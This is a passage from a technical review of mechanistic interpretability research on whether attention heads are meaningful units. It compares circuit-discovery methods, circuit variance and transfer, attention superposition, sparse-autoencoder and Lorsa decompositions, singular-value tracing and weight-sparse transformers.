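| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits are consistent but hardly specific to their task, whereas the neuron circuits are specific but hardly consistent. The exception is indirect object identification (IOI), where zeroing the neuron circuit did not affect accuracy. That circuit contains no attention heads, which are the components that move the names.

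In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits, but their average reuse was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and more than 90% for components.

### Two methods, two circuits

The method used to find a circuit affected which components it contained more than the choice of task did. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 components with this overlap would share seven or eight. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, or about 14 shared components out of 20.

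Part of the disagreement may arise because RelP treats attention patterns as fixed. Its gradient doesn't pass through queries and keys, so a head gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. On IOI, this would discount the S-inhibition heads, which act on the queries of the name movers. EAP-IG includes such effects, so the two methods measure somewhat different things. Agreement between them would be better evidence that a head belongs in the circuit than a high score from either one.

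### How much of this applies to heads

Li and Subramani attribute the overlap between tasks largely to MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, 20 to 24 of the 24 components in the top 10% are MLP blocks, on average. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so the circuits for any two tasks almost inevitably overlap heavily. These circuits contain hardly any attention heads, so they can't be used to test whether heads are specific to a task.

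The other models have more heads in their circuits. The table gives the range over the six tasks.

| Model | Heads in EAP-IG circuits | Gap, EAP-IG | Heads in RelP circuits | Gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0–17% | 0.4 | 39–81% | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0–5% | 1.1 | 38–73% | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51–74% | −0.6 | 47–82% | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 53–70% | 0.2 | 44–75% | 1.1 |
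| Qwen3 4B | 63–71% | 2.7 | 61–82% | −1.0 |

The average gap of 5.4 points under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. The number of heads doesn't explain why their RelP circuits are more specific, because the Llama and Qwen circuits contain at least as many heads and have gaps near zero. The lack of specificity therefore can't be due entirely to MLP blocks outnumbering heads.

MLP blocks could hide differences between heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, the example circuits for addition contain all 28 of the model's MLP blocks along with 42 heads. Zeroing most of a model's MLP blocks may damage performance on every task so badly that it no longer matters which heads are zeroed with them. Li and Subramani did not zero a circuit's heads separately from its MLP blocks, so their main result applies to mixed sets of heads and MLP blocks.

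In a further experiment that comes closer to testing heads, Li and Subramani separated the components that two task circuits share from those that belong to only one. The shared components are mostly MLP blocks, while heads occur mainly in the exclusive parts. Zeroing the part exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, zeroing the exclusive part harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. This is some evidence that heads, too, are often not specific to one task, although the exclusive parts also contain MLP blocks.

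Some heads serve many tasks. Three belong to all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B. Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention from the last token to the marker at the start of the text. Head 15.18 attends to whatever the task requires, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Zeroing a head like 15.18 would impair performance on several tasks, even though the head carries different information in each. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may be a strength of the model rather than a flaw in the method.

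### New samples and new wording

Even when the task and method are fixed, the selected edges depend on the prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated the effect of sampling new prompts from the effect of rephrasing them.

To test whether circuits are stable across samples of prompts, researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They attribute part of the variation to the scoring method EAP-IG, which multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the way. They propose CEAP, which multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs in that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first of two steps and then stays at 3, and the gradient of the metric is 1 during the first step and 0 during the second. The metric rises by 3. EAP-IG gives $3 \times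 0.5 = 1.5$, while CEAP gives $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 0 = 3$. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits were generally at least as stable as EAP-IG's and similarly faithful.

Even with better scoring, circuits still depended on the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts used several sentence templates, and their circuits fell into two groups, overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied with the template on IOI and in Pythia-160M. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one prompt to patch the model on another. The patch was meant to make the model favour plural verbs, but it made the model favour singular verbs instead. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test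 every possible wording.

In the sparse models that Wu and colleagues examined, where most weights are zero, circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore mean only that the models reuse a smaller set of components more often, rather than that they use one compact circuit for all templates.

### Testing a circuit on another variant

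Circuits with different edges can behave the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits found on one variant of a task work on another in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their 32 variants changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter, for example by using three people instead of two in IOI, or single letters instead of names.

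Each variant's circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges by EAP-IG score. A transfer counted as a failure if one variant's circuit was less faithful on a second variant than the second variant's own circuit was, by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding (which object is in which box) | 28 | 70 | 3 |
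| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Failures by this standard can be small, but some were large. In Qwen, a circuit for retrieving the first of several objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The many one-way transfers suggest that one variant often needs only part of what another needs. Only the seven pairs in the last column give clear evidence of separate mechanisms, and even there the two circuits had a median overlap of 45%. That is far more than the 4.1% that Chen and colleagues reached by penalising overlap, so edge overlap and transfer can't substitute for each other.

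Rai and colleagues also mixed prompts from two different tasks and searched for a single circuit. In Llama, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. A faithful circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms, and this cannot be detected from its score.

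Rai and colleagues found poor transfer between tasks, while Li and Subramani found that one task's circuit mattered about as much to other tasks as to its own. Both may be right, because Rai and colleagues ran each circuit alone and Li and Subramani removed it from the model. If two tasks share some components, removing either circuit can break both tasks, even if neither circuit alone has everything the other task needs. The studies also used different units, and two tasks can use the same heads through different edges, which a list of heads would not show.

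To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their edge scores before looking for circuits. This separated examples from different tasks without using task labels. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, and in four of these pairs the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Circuits from random groups did so in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than chance, so it can suggest where mechanisms differ but can't establish that they do.

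## When one head is not one unit

The roles in the IOI circuit, such as "name mover" and "induction head", come from experiments on one kind of prompt. Anyone who treats such a role as the head's function in the model assumes that the head does the same thing on other text and does it alone. Both assumptions can fail, because a head can serve several unrelated functions, and several heads can share a function that none of them performs by itself. The IOI circuit is therefore mainly evidence about what its heads do on IOI prompts, although *HydraHead* (2026) cites it as evidence that heads are meaningful units and fine-grained enough to capture a complex computation.

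### Heads with several functions

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they took the ten autoencoder features most closely tied to it and checked whether those features were related. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, and they estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. The estimate is rough because it relies on people judging only ten features per head, and they could miss what seemingly unrelated features have in common.

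Kissane and colleagues checked one head without relying on the autoencoder. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, seemed to copy digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and to complete the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated the layer 10 heads one at a time. Ablating 10.2 changed the model's loss the most on both tasks.

One head can serve several functions because its output has up to 64 dimensions. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the weight matrices of heads into independent directions. It reports separate directions in name mover 9.6 for semantic separation, entity salience and the start of a sequence. Ablating the whole head removes them all at once. This may partly explain why Li and Subramani found that removing one task's components often harms other tasks as well.

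### One function in two heads

The opposite case is easier to see in a small constructed example. Suppose a model must copy a number from token $p$ to the current token and ignore the number at token $q$. The number at $p$ is 1 and the number at $q$ is 5. The model has two heads, which write to the same direction of the residual stream:

| | Weight on $p$ | Weight on $q$ | Factor applied to the average | Amount written |
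|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Both | | | | 1 |

The total is the number at $p$, whatever the numbers are, because $2(0.5p + 0.5q) - q = p$. Yet neither head attends only to $p$, and head 2 doesn't attend to it at all. Ablating head 1 leaves a total of −5, and ablating head 2 leaves 6. Someone who studied head 2 alone would conclude that it suppresses the number at $q$.

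Each head can still perform its own function in other directions of the residual stream, so two heads can carry three functions. Researchers call this attention superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a constructed model that fits five functions into two heads.

Redundant heads differ from the two heads in the example because they can replace one another. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested ten heads of the IOI circuit in all 1,024 combinations and found that heads with the same role were mostly redundant. Heads from successive early steps of the circuit mostly had a joint effect that neither had alone. Such a pair isn't necessarily in superposition either, because one head may depend on the other's output.

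Some heads that look redundant do different things. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row recur. When they altered real examples so that only one token matched, 5.1's average attention to the token after the match fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's average was still 0.43 after the same change.

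### Evidence for superposition in trained models

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for shared functions with multitoken transcoders. A multitoken transcoder is a trained substitute for an attention layer, and its units are features that move between tokens:

1. An encoder computes the strength $s_{fj}$ of each feature $f$ at each source token $j$.
2. The transcoder moves this strength to other tokens by a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. The weights $\lambda_{fh}$ are the feature's head loadings.
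3. At the destination token, the feature adds its own direction $d_f$ to the output.

Leaving out constants, the output at token $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_j \Big( \sum_h \lambda_{fh} A_{ij}^h \Big) s_{fj}$$

In the constructed example, a single feature with loadings of 2 and −1 would describe the whole mechanism. Negative loadings also occur in practice. Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, although Jermyn and colleagues don't know what purpose this serves.

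To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained the same kind of transcoder on an 18-layer model but allowed each feature only one head. The restricted transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They call this a moderate update towards superposition and describe all their results as preliminary. A less restricted transcoder usually fits better anyway, so the loss of interpretability is perhaps more informative than the feature count. They judged the features by inspection rather than by intervening on the original model.

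They also found signs that functions span several layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. If this reflects shared functions, then even a whole layer's attention output is too small a unit for some functions. But the result may have a simpler explanation. Both layers read the same residual stream, so information that persists between them could appear in both sets of value vectors even if their heads perform separate functions.

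### Splitting a layer's output into features

A sparse autoencoder can split the output of a whole attention layer into features, without anyone deciding in advance what each head does. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small, using the head vectors concatenated before the output matrix mixes them. A feature that several heads produce together can then be a single unit.

Each feature's direction is a list of 768 numbers, which one can cut into 12 slices of 64, one per head. If $d_{i,h}$ is the slice of feature $i$ for head $h$, the share of that head is

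$$\frac{\|d_{i,h}\|}{\sum_{k} \|d_{i,k}\|}$$

With two heads and slices of length 0.6 and 0.8, the shares would be 43% and 57%. This measure depends only on the autoencoder's weights, and it can mislead because the output matrix may shrink a long slice or enlarge a short one. On a particular prompt, each head's contribution has an exact value, because the feature's strength, before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, is a sum of one term per head plus a constant.

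Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. Kissane and colleagues measured the damage from replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared it with the damage from setting them to zero. In GPT-2 small, the autoencoders avoided 76% to 99% of the damage caused by zeroing, depending on the layer, with 3 to 21 active features per token on average. For one layer of Gemma 2B, the autoencoder avoided 75% with 90 active features. About 80% of the features they sampled in GPT-2 small were interpretable.

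Wang and colleagues had shown that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit transmit a position, but they didn't establish how the model represents it. Kissane and colleagues used the features to help settle this question. They zeroed the layer 5 features one at a time and found three with a notable effect on the logit difference. All three seemed to respond to a repeated word according to whether it had first appeared before or after "and". In the running example, the repeated name, "John", first appears after "and".

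They then tested this idea without the autoencoder, by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". In one experiment, the patched values came from prompts with different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the name, but with the repeated name in the same position relative to "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against zeroing the outputs. In the other experiment, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on the word "and", not just on the order of the names or the distance between them, which a list of induction heads could not have shown.

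The features describe what an attention layer writes, but they don't explain why its heads attend to particular tokens.

### Thousands of narrow heads

He and colleagues replace the layer itself. Their method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), trains a large set of new heads to predict the original layer's output from its input. Each new head reads one direction $w_V^h$ of the residual stream and writes one direction $w_O^h$, so a single number gives its activity at a token:

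$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h \, (w_V^h \cdot x_j)$$

Only the most active heads contribute to the output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 narrow heads replace the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 of them are active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 narrow heads replace the 32 heads of a layer, and 128 are active at each token. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

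Narrow heads can show how a model divides up a task. In Llama's answer to "36+62=", three narrow heads move the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. He et al. used path patching to find heads like these. They also found narrow versions of known types such as induction heads and name movers. A language model rated how well short descriptions fit the heads, and the ratings were about as good as for autoencoder features. In 24 comparisons on Pythia, narrow heads did better in six, worse in three and about the same in the rest.

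He and colleagues expressed each narrow head as a mixture of Pythia's original heads to see where it came from. About half came mainly from one head, a quarter from two and a quarter from three or more. Elsewhere they say that only about 25% of the functions are spread over several heads, which matches the share from three or more heads but leaves out the quarter that came from two. One narrow head that predicts a repeated "you" came almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, which both perform induction. So part of the spread may reflect redundancy rather than a function that needs both heads.

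The narrow heads are also not fully independent, because groups of them share query and key weights. The 6,000 heads in a Pythia layer have only 96 separate attention patterns. When He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, performance dropped sharply. In one comparison, the replacement failed to reproduce about 11% of the variance in the attention output, or 12.4% if it had to keep the original query and key weights. Most of the narrow heads were never active, and an early search for pairs that work together across layers found none.

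### Features that attract attention

Neither attention-output features nor multitoken transcoders explain how an attention pattern forms. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting the attention score that enters the softmax. If each residual state is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. With $a_m$ and $a_n$ for the strengths of features $m$ and $n$, and $v_m$ and $v_n$ for their directions,

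$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\, a_n(j)\, v_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

The unit here is a pair of features, one at each token. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to the connection between a source feature $s$ at token $j$ and a target feature $t$ at token $i$ in the next layer:

$$a_s a_t \left( v_t^\top W_{OV}^h v_s \right) A_{ij}^h$$

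Heads thus remain in the account as carriers of information, but they no longer need a single role.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Attention from the last token to the earlier "Sue" comes mainly from two pairs of features. A "Mary" feature at the last token matches a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles is present at both tokens and matches itself. Mixed pairs contribute little, so the attention score combines two separate comparisons, and an attention pattern would show only their combined result.

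In another example, the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, but only in the queries of these heads. Both groups changed where they attended, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence that the features control the heads, at least on this prompt.

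The features come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues had also tried attention-output features and multitoken transcoders, but found that these accumulate more error from layer to layer. With the residual-stream features, they could trace how the model attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, but error terms still hid part of how it recognises that option as correct. A token's score explains the attention it receives only in comparison with other tokens' scores, and the method does not automatically pick out the features that make those other scores lower.

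An effect similar to the self-repair in the IOI circuit appears in these experiments. For a repeated name, Kamath and colleagues had to alter about 3% to 10% of the model's heads to change the prediction. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

### Directions in a head's own weights

One can also split an attention score without training anything. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use the singular value decomposition, which writes a head's query-key matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part has a strength $\sigma_k$, a direction $u_k$ for the attending token and a direction $v_k$ for the token it attends to. The score then becomes

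$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k \,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

This sum is exact, so there is no reconstruction error at this stage. Franco and Crovella then discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. If the terms were 5, 3, 1, −0.5 and −1, they would discard the last three and keep 5 and 3, whose sum of 8 is close to the full score of 7.5. On IOI prompts, usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remain, and often only two or three. Previous token head 4.11 mainly uses one direction, while duplicate token head 3.0 uses many, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

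The directions that remain after filtering form the signal the head responds to. To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella measure how much each earlier head writes along them, keep the main contributors and repeat the procedure for those heads. Many earlier heads seem to influence name movers 9.9 and 10.0 before the filtering, but S-inhibition head 8.6 stands out for both afterwards.

When restricted to its most frequent edges, the trace included 69% of the heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and about half of the trace's heads belonged to that circuit. The earlier circuit is itself incomplete, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the trace is wrong. Interventions test the trace more directly. Removing the signal on an edge usually lowered the logit difference and strengthening it raised the difference, even though these changes barely altered the residual stream. The traces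 leave out MLPs, and they follow a head only when more than half of its attention is on one token.

### The same head with different signals

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refine this method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their unit is one earlier component writing in one singular direction. They estimate how much each such signal affects the attention weight after the softmax, which accounts for competition between tokens, then remove the strongest signals until the weight falls below a threshold. Compared with an earlier version of the method, this reduces the average circuit for an IOI prompt from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

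They also had a language model describe each signal based on the texts where the signal was strongest. A description passed if it fitted those texts significantly better than it fitted random texts. In GPT-2 small, 63% of descriptions passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Many signals in Gemma-2 2B therefore have no clear description yet.

These circuits allow a direct comparison between heads and smaller units on the same task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two groups according to which name comes first. Name mover 9.9 belongs to both groups but receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, as in "When John and Mary … John", several earlier heads mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair, which leads 9.9 to attend to "Mary". When "Mary" comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A list of heads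 would include 9.9 in both cases without showing this difference. The first mechanism fits well with what Kissane and colleagues found about "and" using a different method.

A similar pattern appears across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese share components, but some of the signals between them are specific to one language. Li and Subramani's finding that tasks reuse the same components is therefore compatible with more specialised mechanisms inside those components. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the language evidence is limited, because four languages give only six pairs to compare. Their method tests whether a signal causes attention, but a signal that does so doesn't always cause the answer. The method also doesn't trace what led an MLP to write a signal.

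### Models with few connections

Researchers can also train a model so that its parts are simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The nodes of their circuits are much smaller than heads. Each node is an MLP neuron, a single coordinate of a head's query, key or value vectors (an attention channel), or a point where a component reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. A single coordinate of a head vector can have a meaning of its own here, unlike in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the vector would usually turn zero weights into nonzero ones.

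One circuit decides whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The same head uses the second signal as its value, and its output favours the matching mark.

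The head needs only one query-key channel and one value channel for this. A circuit with the whole head as one unit would not show how the head uses the two signals.

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits on 20 simple tasks using mean ablation, which holds every node outside the circuit at its average activation. For a given accuracy, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with the same overall training loss. Removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model severely harmed the model's performance. They still regard mean ablation as an imperfect test and think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

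In a circuit for closing nested lists, one head averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens, and the model uses this average to judge how deeply the list is nested. The average shrinks as the list gets longer, which predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability. In more complex tasks, concepts are still often spread over several nodes that also serve other purposes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones are interpretable, far more than in ordinary models.

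To connect their results to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These interventions show that the two models' representations correspond to some extent, but not that the dense model's heads contain the same small circuits.
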